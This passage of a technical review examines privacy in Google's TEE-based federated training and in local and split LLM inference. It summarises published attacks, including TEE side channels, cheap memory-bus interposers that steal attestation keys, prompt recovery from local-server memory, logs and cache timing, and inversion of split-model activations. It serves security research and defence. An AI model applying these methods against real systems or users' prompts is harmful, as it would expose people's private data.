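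The checks have gaps. A log entry shows that a program is public, but it doesn't show that anyone has read it. Google signs the entries itself. Phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but they didn't in the production system that Eichner and colleagues described. Anyone who looked could see a policy that released private data, but perhaps only after some phones had accepted it. Google also supplies the code that performs the checks on the phone. That code is open source, but it has to be built into apps that may be proprietary, and the phone can't attest its software to its owner the way the server attests its software to the phone.

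The key service eventually deletes its keys, which makes the uploads unreadable. With a 30-day limit, six days of collecting data would leave 24 days for training. Daly and colleagues say this limit is enforced on a "best-effort basis". A TEE has no trusted clock, as Eichner and colleagues explain, so an operator who supplied old timestamps could keep the keys usable for longer.

### More phones and less noise

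Google first used this design in Gboard for counting, which is simpler than training. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The privacy guarantee was an ε of ln 3 per device per week, so one phone's data could make any outcome at most about three times as likely.

The first gain was that more phones contributed to training. For the Japanese model, the older system had used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones, and another 6.5 million had received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Nearly all the available phones that didn't upload in that time had no suitable data. A phone has much less to do when it only prepares an upload, so interruptions rarely matter.

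Storing the uploads also lets the server better schedule when it uses each one. For an English model, the server had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round, so it could go through all of them in about 1,800 rounds. It used no phone's data more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the older system, phones took part when they were free, so one phone could take part eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between turns. To keep zCDP at 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of only 5.16, while the older one would have needed 9.54.

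Daly and colleagues then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment.

| | Production model | Model from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Best average success for an attacker starting from even odds | 71% | 63% |
| Training time | Two months | Three weeks |

Typing speed and the share of suggestions that people corrected did not change meaningfully. The 0.641 is recalculated for the same noise method, so the improvement doesn't come from a change in accounting. The percentages follow from the bound Φ(√(ρ/2)), where ρ is the zCDP parameter.

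Most of this privacy gain comes from having all the data in storage before training starts, which federated learning originally set out to avoid. The TEEs are meant to make that storage acceptable. A further gain may be possible, because the operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses. If the system hid this, the random choice of uploads would itself add privacy, so the same noise would give a stronger guarantee.

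In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, or weights, and proposed moving the computation to servers partly to exceed that limit. The new system removes the phone's memory and battery as constraints, but so far Google has used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Training much larger models efficiently may require graphics processors (GPUs) inside the TEEs and faster communication between them.

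### What the host can observe without opening the TEE

Encryption hides the contents of a TEE's memory, but information can still leak to the host machine through the program's timing, message lengths or the order in which it uses memory. Such a leak is called a side channel. The differential privacy guarantee, a zCDP of 0.215, limits what the released model reveals but not what the host learns from a side channel.

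*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025; presented at a security conference in February 2026) measured such leaks on AMD hardware. It assumes an attacker who controls the host's software but has no physical access to the machine. One target was the code Google had released for word discovery in Gboard. This code counts submitted items, adds noise and discards rare items. The researchers ran it on ten copies of one web address and on nine copies plus a different address, and the pattern of memory use visibly differed.

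In a simplified version of the code, where every submission except the target's was fake, the attacker could always tell which of two addresses the target had submitted. In a harder test, the address came from a list of 1,000 popular sites, including 301 whose endings might reveal a user's country or language. The attacker could always tell whether the address was one of the 301, but was less reliable at identifying which one, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

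These results don't measure how much the 2026 training system leaks. An attacker would also have to steer the target's upload to a machine they were observing, which is hard if an independent company relays the traffic. But Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that secret program components probably make side-channel attacks more effective. Zhang and colleagues showed that code supplied by an attacker could signal data to a colluding host at 497 kilobits per second.

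AMD, Intel and Arm do not promise that their TEEs will prevent leaks through memory pages and processor caches, and leave the problem to application developers. AMD has planned hardware changes to address leaks through some other channels. The maintainers of the affected software, including Google's, acknowledged the findings and said they were working on stronger protection. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines similar problems in Intel's TEEs.

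Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, describe one of Google's repairs. In an early version of the counting software, an encrypted message between two TEEs was 190 bytes long if the last phone had submitted an item already on the list and 217 bytes if the item was new. The software now adds padding of random length, chosen so that the message's length is differentially private. They propose using noise in a similar way to hide how much memory a program uses. They list four other channels as open research problems, including message timing and the order of memory accesses. Both defences are for counting and adding, and neither automatically works for training.

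### Attacks on server memory

Three attacks published in 2025 use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory, and equipment for recording memory traffic | Keys that sign attestation evidence |
| Battering RAM | Limited access to an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory, and a device costing under €50 | Protected memory, which the attacker can also corrupt |
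| TEE.fail | Access to an Intel or AMD server with newer DDR5 memory, control of its operating system, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Encryption keys and, in some cases, attestation keys |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers obtained some attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status, and used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's protected GPUs. The GPU attack matters for Google's plans because larger models may need GPUs.

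The theft of an attestation key is worse than a leak of one server's memory. Whoever has the key can sign evidence that an approved program is running in a TEE, even if the program is neither approved nor in a TEE. A phone that still accepts the chip the key came from would find a valid signature and the expected hashes, and would encrypt its data for the attacker.

In response to TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), AMD said it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its design. SC Media reports that Intel plans none either. Some users of the technology have understood its scope differently; *SNPGuard*, for example, describes AMD's TEEs as protecting against an attacker with physical access.

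An outside hacker would struggle to carry out these attacks in a guarded data centre, but the operator already has physical access, and attestation is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks in 2024 because such attacks required great sophistication and had no known remedy. The low cost of the 2025 equipment weakens the first reason. Attackers may not always need physical access, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

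### Whether control can replace location

Under the 2019 definition of federated learning, each client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) still described the method as keeping raw typing on each user's device. In 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that a complete system should instead let clients keep full control over their data, over which programs may use it, and over how far the results are anonymised. The new Gboard system does not meet the 2019 definition because it uploads users' data, but it is designed to meet the 2024 one.

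One argument for controlling how servers use data is that keeping it on the device protects it imperfectly. A model update can reveal much of the text it was computed from, a dishonest server can get around secure aggregation, and nobody outside Google could check that the older system added the promised noise. In the new system, anyone can check the public programs that limit each person's contribution, add the noise and release the results, although some code that processes one user's data at a time may stay secret. Eichner and colleagues add that a dishonest operator alone could defeat the older system, while a breach of the new one would also require a hardware flaw.

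Supporters of keeping data on the device can answer that the first of those failures has already happened. No fix is planned for the known physical attacks, so protection against an operator with access to the machines depends on the operator's honesty and internal security. Keeping data on the device also limits the damage if other protections fail, because an attacker can't steal data from a server that never received it. The new system, by contrast, holds typed text from millions of phones in one place for weeks.

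| Design | What the operator sees if the protection holds | What it could see if the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Phones send updates under secure aggregation, and the server adds noise | Exact totals and the finished model | Individual updates |
| Phones send encrypted updates to TEEs | Models with noise already added | Individual updates |
| Phones send encrypted training data to TEEs | Models with noise already added | The training data |

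Eichner and colleagues describe the design in the middle row, which satisfies both tests. Phones still compute updates, and attested servers combine them. Compared with the new system, this design gives up the potential to train larger models and some scheduling advantages. How much safety it adds depends on how much an update reveals. When a small client adapts a language model, an attacker may recover most of the text from the update, so keeping the text on the phone helps less than it seems to. Keeping data on the phone helps more when the update reveals only a rough summary of it.

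While the server hardware is secure, what an operator can learn depends more on the controls on data use than on where the data are held. Location matters more for what a hardware failure could expose. A company that moves from keeping data on the device to controlling their use on servers should therefore change what it tells users. "Your data never leave your device" is false of the 2026 system. An accurate promise would be that the data leave in encrypted form and that, provided the server hardware is secure, published programs control how the servers use the data and what they output.

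Google has been reluctant to rely on the hardware alone. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels in TEEs. To measure how well Android's safety features work, they therefore run a cryptographic aggregation protocol inside the TEEs. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server decrypts only the noisy total, so breaking into the TEE would not expose any individual contribution. The protocol works because the server needs only a sum. It could also protect updates computed on phones, but a program that trains directly on people's text has to decrypt the text first.

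## Applying the principle to inference by running the whole model on the device

A query to a trained model can be as private as any training record. For example, someone might paste in a hospital letter and ask what the diagnosis means. Keeping the query on the device applies the same principle as keeping training examples there, but some protections that work in training don't work for a single query.

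### Two meanings of inference-time privacy

Researchers use the phrase "inference-time privacy" for two problems. *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) reviews one of them, the leakage of training data from finished models through memorised records or attacks such as membership inference. The possible attacker in this case is the person querying the model.

The other problem is input privacy, which means keeping the user's query secret from whoever runs the model. Here the operator is the possible attacker.

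A defence that protects the training data may not protect users' questions, and the reverse is also true. A company could train its model with strong differential privacy and still log every question that users ask. Running the model on the user's device hides the questions from the company, but it also gives the user the weights. Jegorova and colleagues call this white-box access, and it is the most complete access an attacker can have. A hospital that gave patients a diagnostic model to run at home would protect their questions but make it easier to look for traces of the people whose records trained the model.

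### Why one person's answer can't come from a sum

The same kinds of attackers and side channels matter for input privacy as for training. Even if a device keeps the raw text, it may send numbers that an attacker could use to recover that text.

Secure aggregation, however, does not help at inference, because each answer has to depend on one person's input. In the sleep example, the server needed only the total change and the total number of nights, so the phones could hide their individual values in a sum. But if phone A's owner asks a health model whether sleeping 4 hours could explain a headache, adding that question to questions from phones B and C would not answer any of them.

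Noise from the server doesn't help either, because an ordinary server must read the query before it can compute an answer. The phone could instead add noise to the query before sending it, but this makes the answer worse. Suppose a query has m possible versions, each with a different correct answer, and the noise gives ε-differential privacy between any two versions. If the server's reply is correct with probability p for every version, then each of the m − 1 wrong replies must have a probability of at least p/e^ε. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

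p + (m − 1) × p / e^ε ≤ 1

p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1)

At ε = 1, a reply to a yes-or-no question can be right at most 73% of the time. With 100 possible answers, the limit is 2.7%, and it rises to only 48% at ε = 4.5. Gboard's models could achieve similar values of ε with little loss of quality because the noise in each round was spread across thousands of phones, whereas all the noise for a single query falls on that query.

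Inference also has to be fast, because users want answers within seconds. A training system can wait until a phone is charging, or do without that phone altogether. Users may also ask dozens of questions a day, so small leaks of private data can add up.

Five arrangements remain:

| Arrangement | What leaves the device | Where it is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole model locally | Nothing, if the surrounding software is local too | Here |
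| Run the first layers locally and the rest on a server | Activations | "Splitting the model between device and server" |
| Remove private details before asking a remote model | A rewritten query | "Sending a rewritten query to a remote model" |
| Have the server compute on data it can't read | An encrypted query | "Computing on an encrypted query" |
| Use a server whose software the device can check | A query that only approved software can decrypt | "Sending the query to a cloud whose software can be checked" |

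### How large a model fits

Running the whole model locally needs no new cryptography and no trust in a remote operator. The main obstacle is memory. The weights take up

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for trained models, nine billion weights need 18 GB of memory, more than most phones have. Quantisation reduces the size by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, but they reduce the same model to 4.5 GB.

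Real files are somewhat larger than this. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) lists the sizes of four such model files, all in a nominally 4-bit format called Q4_K_M.

| Model | Weights | Size at exactly 4 bits | Actual file | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4 billion | 2.0 GB | 2.84 GB | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 7.5 billion | 3.75 GB | 5.34 GB | 5.7 |
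| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 5.63 GB | 5.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 7.0 GB | 9.05 GB | 5.2 |

Part of the difference comes from the scaling factors that turn the 4-bit codes back into weights. If every 32 weights share one 16-bit factor, the average rises to 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight. The format also keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. For a file of this type, five to six bits per weight is a better estimate than four.

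The device also needs memory for the conversation. A transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A model with 32 layers might store 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. Its cache would take 32 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens. The operating system and other apps need memory as well, so a phone with 8 GB would struggle to run the Qwen model.

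Memory also limits speed, because the device must read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each token. A device that can read 60 GB per second could produce at most about 11 tokens per second from a 5.63 GB file. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the user would wait at least a minute and a half.

### What local models can do in late 2026

Phones and ordinary laptops currently run models with a few billion weights, according to *HARISSA* (2026), a September paper on local deployment. One example is Gemma 4 E2B, which Google adapted for the processor in its Pixel phones. The model's offline uses on the Pixel 10 include planning trips, suggesting recipes and controlling smart-home devices (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*).

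Models this small can be unreliable even when the task is simple. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an attempt to use them in a phone app to write short hints for a word game. The app needed the hints in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Cloud models almost always return JSON correctly when asked, but a small model may add stray formatting, translate the field names or stop halfway. It may also return valid JSON with the wrong content, which is harder for the app to detect.

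Larger local models do much better. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), from October, compares local and hosted models on five kinds of task in a working home-automation system. The best single local model, Gemma4 26B, scored 90.7% overall, slightly ahead of the 89.6% for Haiku 4.5, a small hosted model. Gemma was better at working out what the user wanted but worse at writing code, the only task that clearly separated local from hosted models. On one type of program, both Gemma and Haiku scored 33, while the more capable Sonnet 5 scored 100. At five bits per weight, though, Gemma's 26 billion weights need about 16 GB, so this result applies more to a well-equipped home computer than to a phone.

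*OpenJarvis* (2026), a May study of personal assistants, found that local set-ups matched cloud accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, were 3.2 percentage points less accurate overall, and completed multi-step tasks about four times faster. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. By May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. However, that comparison included models of any size, and the strongest are far too large for a phone.

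Local models are therefore a reasonable choice for short, well-defined tasks such as summarising a message or interpreting a command. They are weakest on questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning, which may also be among the most private, such as questions about a rare diagnosis or a legal dispute. Letting a small model reason for longer often improves its answers, but *HARISSA* describes a wait of more than a minute as unacceptable for a doctor between appointments or for someone using a voice assistant. It proposes that the model reason only when a question requires it and otherwise answer directly.

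Many products instead send hard requests to the cloud, which improves the answers but gives up some of the privacy. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) tested small local models that handled most steps of a task and passed the rest to a stronger model. Under a limit of about 30%, the local models passed on between 27% and 31% of steps. The system succeeded on 73.1% of tasks with a local model of half a billion weights, and on 90.4% with one of three billion. If each step had an independent 30% chance of going to the cloud, only 17% of five-step tasks would stay entirely on the device. A claim that "most processing happens on your device" could therefore be true of such a system even though most tasks sent some data to the cloud.

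### Prompts left in memory and on disk

Local inference removes the remote operator, but other programs and users on the device may still be able to read the queries. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on three popular tools: llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models, and Ollama and LM Studio, two applications that make local models easier to use. The researchers put a unique random string in each prompt and later searched for it in places where it should no longer have been.

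They first tried to attack llama.cpp with a malformed model file. In more than 12 million automated tests over 24 hours, llama.cpp never crashed or loaded a malformed file. This makes it unlikely that the later leaks came from a compromised model, though it doesn't prove that the file reader is secure.

Memory was less well protected. After the server had answered, its memory still held 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt. After 12 clients had used the same server one after another, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. The software had copied each prompt several times while preparing it for the model, then released the memory without erasing it. Moving part of the model's computation to a graphics processor didn't solve the problem, because the ordinary processor still prepared the text.

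Erasing some of these copies reduced the recoverable text from 10.8 MB to 3.35 MB. But prompts from 11 of the 12 clients could still be recovered, the same number as before, because a single surviving copy is enough. Clearing the key-value cache, which was one part of this fix, changed response times by less than 0.6%. Stopping the server removed the copies from the memory that the researchers could examine.

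The assumed attacker is another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension or a plug-in for a code editor. It would need further privileges on some systems, such as Ubuntu, where the default settings stop an ordinary program from reading the memory of a program it didn't start.

Saved files are a more practical concern for most people, because they remain after the program closes and are easier to read. In the tested version of LM Studio, a setting called logSensitiveData was on by default, and the application wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where the researchers could still read them days later. After they turned the setting off and restarted the application, they found no new prompts in the files they searched.

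They found no saved prompts from Ollama, but an earlier study did. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten prompts through August 2025 versions of the same tools. Ollama had saved all ten prompts in a history file, without the model's replies. That file records only prompts typed at the command line, so the results may differ because of how each study entered its prompts. The two studies also tested different versions of the tools.

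Murtuza recovered every prompt and reply from LM Studio's saved conversations, which is less surprising, since users expect a chat application to keep their chats. They may not expect it to keep copies of attached documents after they delete the originals. With llama.cpp, prompts passed in the command that started the program stayed in the computer's command history, while prompts typed during an interactive session left nothing on disk. These tests assume that the investigator can read the disk. Full-disk encryption would protect a laptop stolen while switched off, but not one that someone else uses while it is unlocked.

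### When several people share a local server

An office or a family may run one model on a shared machine. The queries stay on the premises, but the server must keep its users' conversations separate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that llama.cpp's server failed to do this when its option to save conversations was on.

With this option, the server writes the key-value cache to disk so that a client can continue a conversation later. The server checked that each client had a valid access key, but not that the client owned the conversation it requested. In 200 of 200 trials, one client restored another's saved conversation. When the attacker then asked the model to continue, the reply contained the victim's secret in 126 trials. The result varied widely by model, with Gemma and Qwen revealing the secret every time and Phi-4 revealing it once in 50 trials.

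Response times can also leak prompts, even when conversations are not saved. If a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse part of the cache and start its reply sooner. With Qwen, the first token took an average of 47 milliseconds when the beginning was in the cache and 1,150 when it was not. An attacker who suspects that a colleague has pasted in a particular letter can submit its opening and time the response. Response times perfectly distinguished cached from uncached text for all four models, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. The attacker has to guess the text first, so this method is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to reading an unknown prompt.

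Neither attack matters much to someone who runs a server on their own laptop for their own use, as long as nobody else can reach it. But in a search on 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Some owners may have intended this, and the researchers did not try to read anyone's prompts, so the count does not show whether any conversations leaked. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can open it to others.

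### Android's protected space for on-device AI

Assistants built into an operating system have access to more than what the user types. To prepare someone for a meeting, an assistant might combine their calendar, emails and draft documents, then save a summary. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue that privacy depends on where the model runs, which data the assistant combines and what it keeps. They point out that the people most at risk may include survivors of abuse who share a device with someone who searches the assistant's history.

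On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a system to protect such data on Android phones. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a "secure vault" in a protected virtual machine, separate from the main operating system. The vault can hold a searchable database of personal information, and Google intends it to also run models and assistants. An assistant could then search the user's messages and write a summary inside the vault, releasing only the summary to the rest of the phone.

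A hypervisor that runs beneath both Android and the virtual machine keeps the two separate. According to the Android Open Source Project, the main system can't read the virtual machine's memory unless the virtual machine shares it, even if an attacker has taken over the main system. The hypervisor also wipes memory before returning it to the main system, which would keep the main system from finding old prompts there but wouldn't erase copies inside a virtual machine that was still running. The hypervisor has passed a demanding security certification, SESIP Level 5, and Google calls it the first software of its kind for mass-market electronics to do so. The certificate doesn't cover the AI software that runs above the hypervisor.

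AISeal resembles the TEEs that Google uses for training, but it is meant to protect the owner's data from malicious software on the same phone, not from a company that operates the machine. It can't protect a summary once the vault has released it, because a compromised main system could read the text on its way to the screen.

The part of AISeal most relevant to private queries, running models inside the vault, is also unfinished. Ang and Jiang describe it as a future integration with AICore, Android's existing service for local models, so the announcement doesn't show that today's on-device queries have this protection.

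### Checking whether a product is local

A product can run its model on the device and still send data elsewhere for web searches, crash reports or difficult questions. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, examined the public documents for four features: Apple's and Android's local-model services, Microsoft's Recall (which saves searchable pictures of a user's screen) and Apple's private cloud service. For all four, the documents did not make clear whether users would get adequate notice when the feature called another tool or sent data out. Chung and Badhe did not test any devices, so their findings identify gaps in the documentation and do not show that any feature secretly uploaded data.

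Anyone with a test device can learn more by checking how it behaves. Test prompts should contain invented details and a unique string, so the tester can search for them without risking real data.

| What to check | How to check it | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Download the model, disconnect the device and try every feature | Cloud use that occurs only when there is a connection |
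| Network traffic | Reconnect and record every address the device contacts during easy, difficult and very long queries | Uploads hours later, or data hidden in encrypted traffic to a familiar address |
| Access from outside | Try to reach the model's server from another device | A server that opens after a change of settings or network |
| Logs and stored history | Search the disk for the unique string, delete the conversation, restart the application and search again | Compressed or encrypted files, and backups elsewhere |
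| Fallback to the cloud | Find the setting that controls it, turn it off and repeat the traffic test with queries the local model can't handle | Other routes out, such as web search or error reports |

The offline test is the easiest, but it shows only that a product can work without the cloud. The traffic test shows whether the product still runs locally when the cloud is available. Ibrahim and colleagues monitored 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to contact an outside server, nor did they see prompts leaving LM Studio. This is good evidence that both applications ran inference locally in the tested versions and settings. However, the LM Studio prompts were still in a plain-text log, which the traffic test alone would have missed.

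Searching for the unique string works best on plain text. An assistant may store a summary or a numerical representation of a document, and these may not contain the string. The tester can check for them by deleting the original and then asking the assistant about the invented details. If its answers still include those details, some copy or summary remains.

The tests need repeating after updates, because an update can change where queries go. In 2025, Apple's Foundation Models, a toolkit for app developers, used only a model on the device. In 2026, Apple added options to use its private cloud or other companies' models. An app built with the toolkit could have passed every test in 2025 and started sending queries off the device in 2026.

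## Splitting the model between device and server

A device that can't hold a whole model can still run part of it. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends their activations to a server, which runs the layers that follow. The user's text stays on the device, but the server can often reconstruct it from the activations.

Researchers first split networks to save time and energy. Neurosurgeon, a 2017 system, estimated the time and energy each layer of an image network would need, then chose the best place to cut. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) applies the idea to language models and presents the cut as a privacy measure. Other systems divide a model between a TEE and a graphics processor inside one server, which is a different problem because the query has already left the device.

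### Where the cuts go and what they cost

In the simplest split, the device keeps the embedding table and the first few layers. The server runs the rest of the transformer, whose last step turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. The server also chooses the next token, so it has the answer in plain text. Other designs keep the last layers on the device too, so the server runs only the middle of the model and returns activations instead of words.

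Cunningham's system makes this second cut in Mistral 7B, a public model with 32 layers. A home computer ran the embedding and the first two and last two layers, while a rented cloud machine ran the 28 in between.

Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 8,192 bytes at two bytes each. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so two bytes would be enough to identify each token. The device therefore sends about 4,000 times as much data as it would by sending the text as token IDs, and the activations are more than large enough to encode the text.

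Network delay limits speed more than bandwidth does. The model can't start a token until it has chosen the previous one, so each token needs its own round trip to the server. If the round trip takes 80 milliseconds, the system can produce at most 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 tokens per second, even with instant computation. Cunningham's tests measured 8.3 tokens per second, or about 120 milliseconds per token: 77 on the network, 26 on the home computer, 16 in the cloud and 1 for packing the data.

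Lookahead decoding is meant to produce more than one token per round trip between device and server. While generating text, the system also guesses several future tokens and stores short runs of them. When the newest token matches the start of a stored run, the device sends the rest of the run to be checked. The model can check several positions in one pass, and the device keeps the guessed tokens before the first one the model would not have chosen. If the model always picks its most likely token, the text is the same as without lookahead.

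With runs of three tokens, each trip produced 1.21 tokens on average, but speed rose only from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second because the longer messages made each trip slower. Repetitive text gained most. With runs of five, computer code reached 10.5 tokens per second, while creative writing fell to 8.2. Cunningham also reports 13 to 17 tokens per second from informal sessions with another cloud provider. The same sessions ran at 10.9 without lookahead, which is hard to reconcile with the timed tests because an 80-millisecond trip plus 26 milliseconds of local work would allow only 9.4.

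The home computer could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens per second, so splitting that model made it more than four times slower. Splitting makes more sense for a model that doesn't fit in the home computer's graphics memory. A 12-billion-weight model, which needs about 24 GB at 16 bits per weight, took 4.9 GB of that memory when split and ran at 8.0 tokens per second without lookahead.

### Different prompts give different activations

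It might seem that a few layers of mixing and rescaling would make many prompts indistinguishable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s) be the activation at the last token of prompt s. For a standard transformer that writes from left to right, with random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps,

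s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one. This holds for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. The usual parts of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts' activations identical. Gradient descent can't map a region with volume onto a set with none, so training doesn't make them identical either.

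Someone could still build a model that produces the same activations for two different prompts, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover rounding in computer arithmetic. To check real models, the researchers compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits produced no matches either.

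The theorem shows that different prompts produce different activations, but not how large the differences are, and it doesn't provide a fast way to recover a prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time, much as DAGER does from gradients.

For example, suppose a model knows three words, with embeddings of 1 for "no", 3 for "rash" and 4 for "fever". The device's only layer adds half the previous word's embedding to the current one. The server receives 1 and 4.5. The 1 must come from "no". The second word would give 1.5 if it were "no", 3.5 for "rash" and 4.5 for "fever", so the prompt was "no fever". The closest two candidates are 1 apart, so the server would still identify the right word if noise shifted the 4.5 by less than 0.5.

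SipIt needs the weights of the device's layers and the activation at every position. In split inference, the device sends all of those activations to the server. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

### Searching for the whole prompt at once

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe ActInv, a faster attack that searches for all the tokens together. It works like gradient inversion, but with activations instead of gradients. The attacker adjusts a guess E at the embeddings to minimise

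1 − cos(F(E), h)

where F stands for the device's layers and h for what the device sent. After 2,000 adjustments, the attacker replaces each guessed embedding with that of the nearest real token.

They tested the attack on general questions from AlpacaEval, averaging 36 tokens, and on patients' questions to doctors from iCliniq, averaging 112. The device ran the first five layers. For all six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion weights, more than 99% of the tokens in the reconstruction were correct. For four Falcon models, the figure was between 96% and 99%. Reconstructing one question took about seven minutes with Qwen3-8B on a single gaming graphics card.

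### What the attacker has to know

Cunningham reports much lower recovery, 59% of tokens with two local layers at the start and 35% with eight. This attacker had much less to work with, which is the main reason for the gap.

| Study | Model and first cut | What the attacker has | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3, after 5 layers | The device's layers | Over 99% |
| Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* | GPT-2, after 6 layers | The public version of layers that the client had fine-tuned | 94.2% |
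| Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* | LLaMA-2 and Mistral, after 4 layers | None of the layers, but a large classifier trained on activations with known text | 87% to 97% |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, after 2 layers | None of the layers, and about 880 activations with known tokens | 59% |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, after 8 layers | The same | 35% |

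Cunningham's attack used a small neural network to predict each token separately from its activation. The network was trained on 880 examples, which covered at most 880 of the model's 32,000 tokens, and such a classifier will almost never predict a token that was absent from its training data. A larger training set would therefore probably have exposed some of the tokens it missed. Cunningham describes the results as a lower bound and says that they varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

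The benefit of a deeper cut is also doubtful. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues moved the cut in LLaMA-2-7B from 4 layers to 16, their attacker's accuracy on medical text fell only from 84.7% to 81.1%. Fan and Wang saw a larger drop, from 99.8% with two layers to 77.7% with seven, but in that test the device also set half of each activation to zero. A deeper cut seems to help mainly when something else has already degraded the activations.

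If the model is public, it is sensible to assume that the server has the device's layers, because anyone can download them and, in many products, the company that runs the server would have supplied them. Cunningham acknowledges that access to the local layers substantially weakens the protection, and suggests that each organisation fine-tune its own layers and keep them private.

Fine-tuning may not hide much, however. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128 short passages, then attacked it. An attacker with only the public weights recovered 94.2% of tokens, compared with 94.8% for one with an exact copy of the client's layers. More extensive fine-tuning could widen the gap. But an operator without a copy of the client's layers could still sign up as an ordinary user, type known text into its own device and train a classifier on what the device sends. This attack would fail only if each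 customer's layers differed enough from everyone else's.

An attacker who recovers 94% of tokens still gets most 32-token passages partly wrong. In the test with public weights, 13.7% of these passages had no errors. During split training, the server also handles gradients, and an attacker who used these as well got 37.8% of the passages exactly right. Recovery also depends on the kind of text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) ran one simple attack on three kinds of text and recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia, 65% from computer code and all of them from artificial clinical notes written to a template. Real clinical notes would be less regular, but forms and standard letters might be similarly easy to recover.

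### Keeping the last layers doesn't hide the answer

Putting the last layers on the device stops the server from reading the answer directly. But the model needs each new token as input to produce the next, so the device runs almost every token of the answer through its first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, as it does for the prompt.

The server also has the activations it returns to the device. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) shows how an attacker can use these together with the activations the device sends. The attacker feeds the returned activations into the public version of the last layers to draft the answer, and uses a small trained model to draft the prompt. It then refines the drafts about 50 tokens at a time until the public version of the first layers reproduces the activations the device sent.

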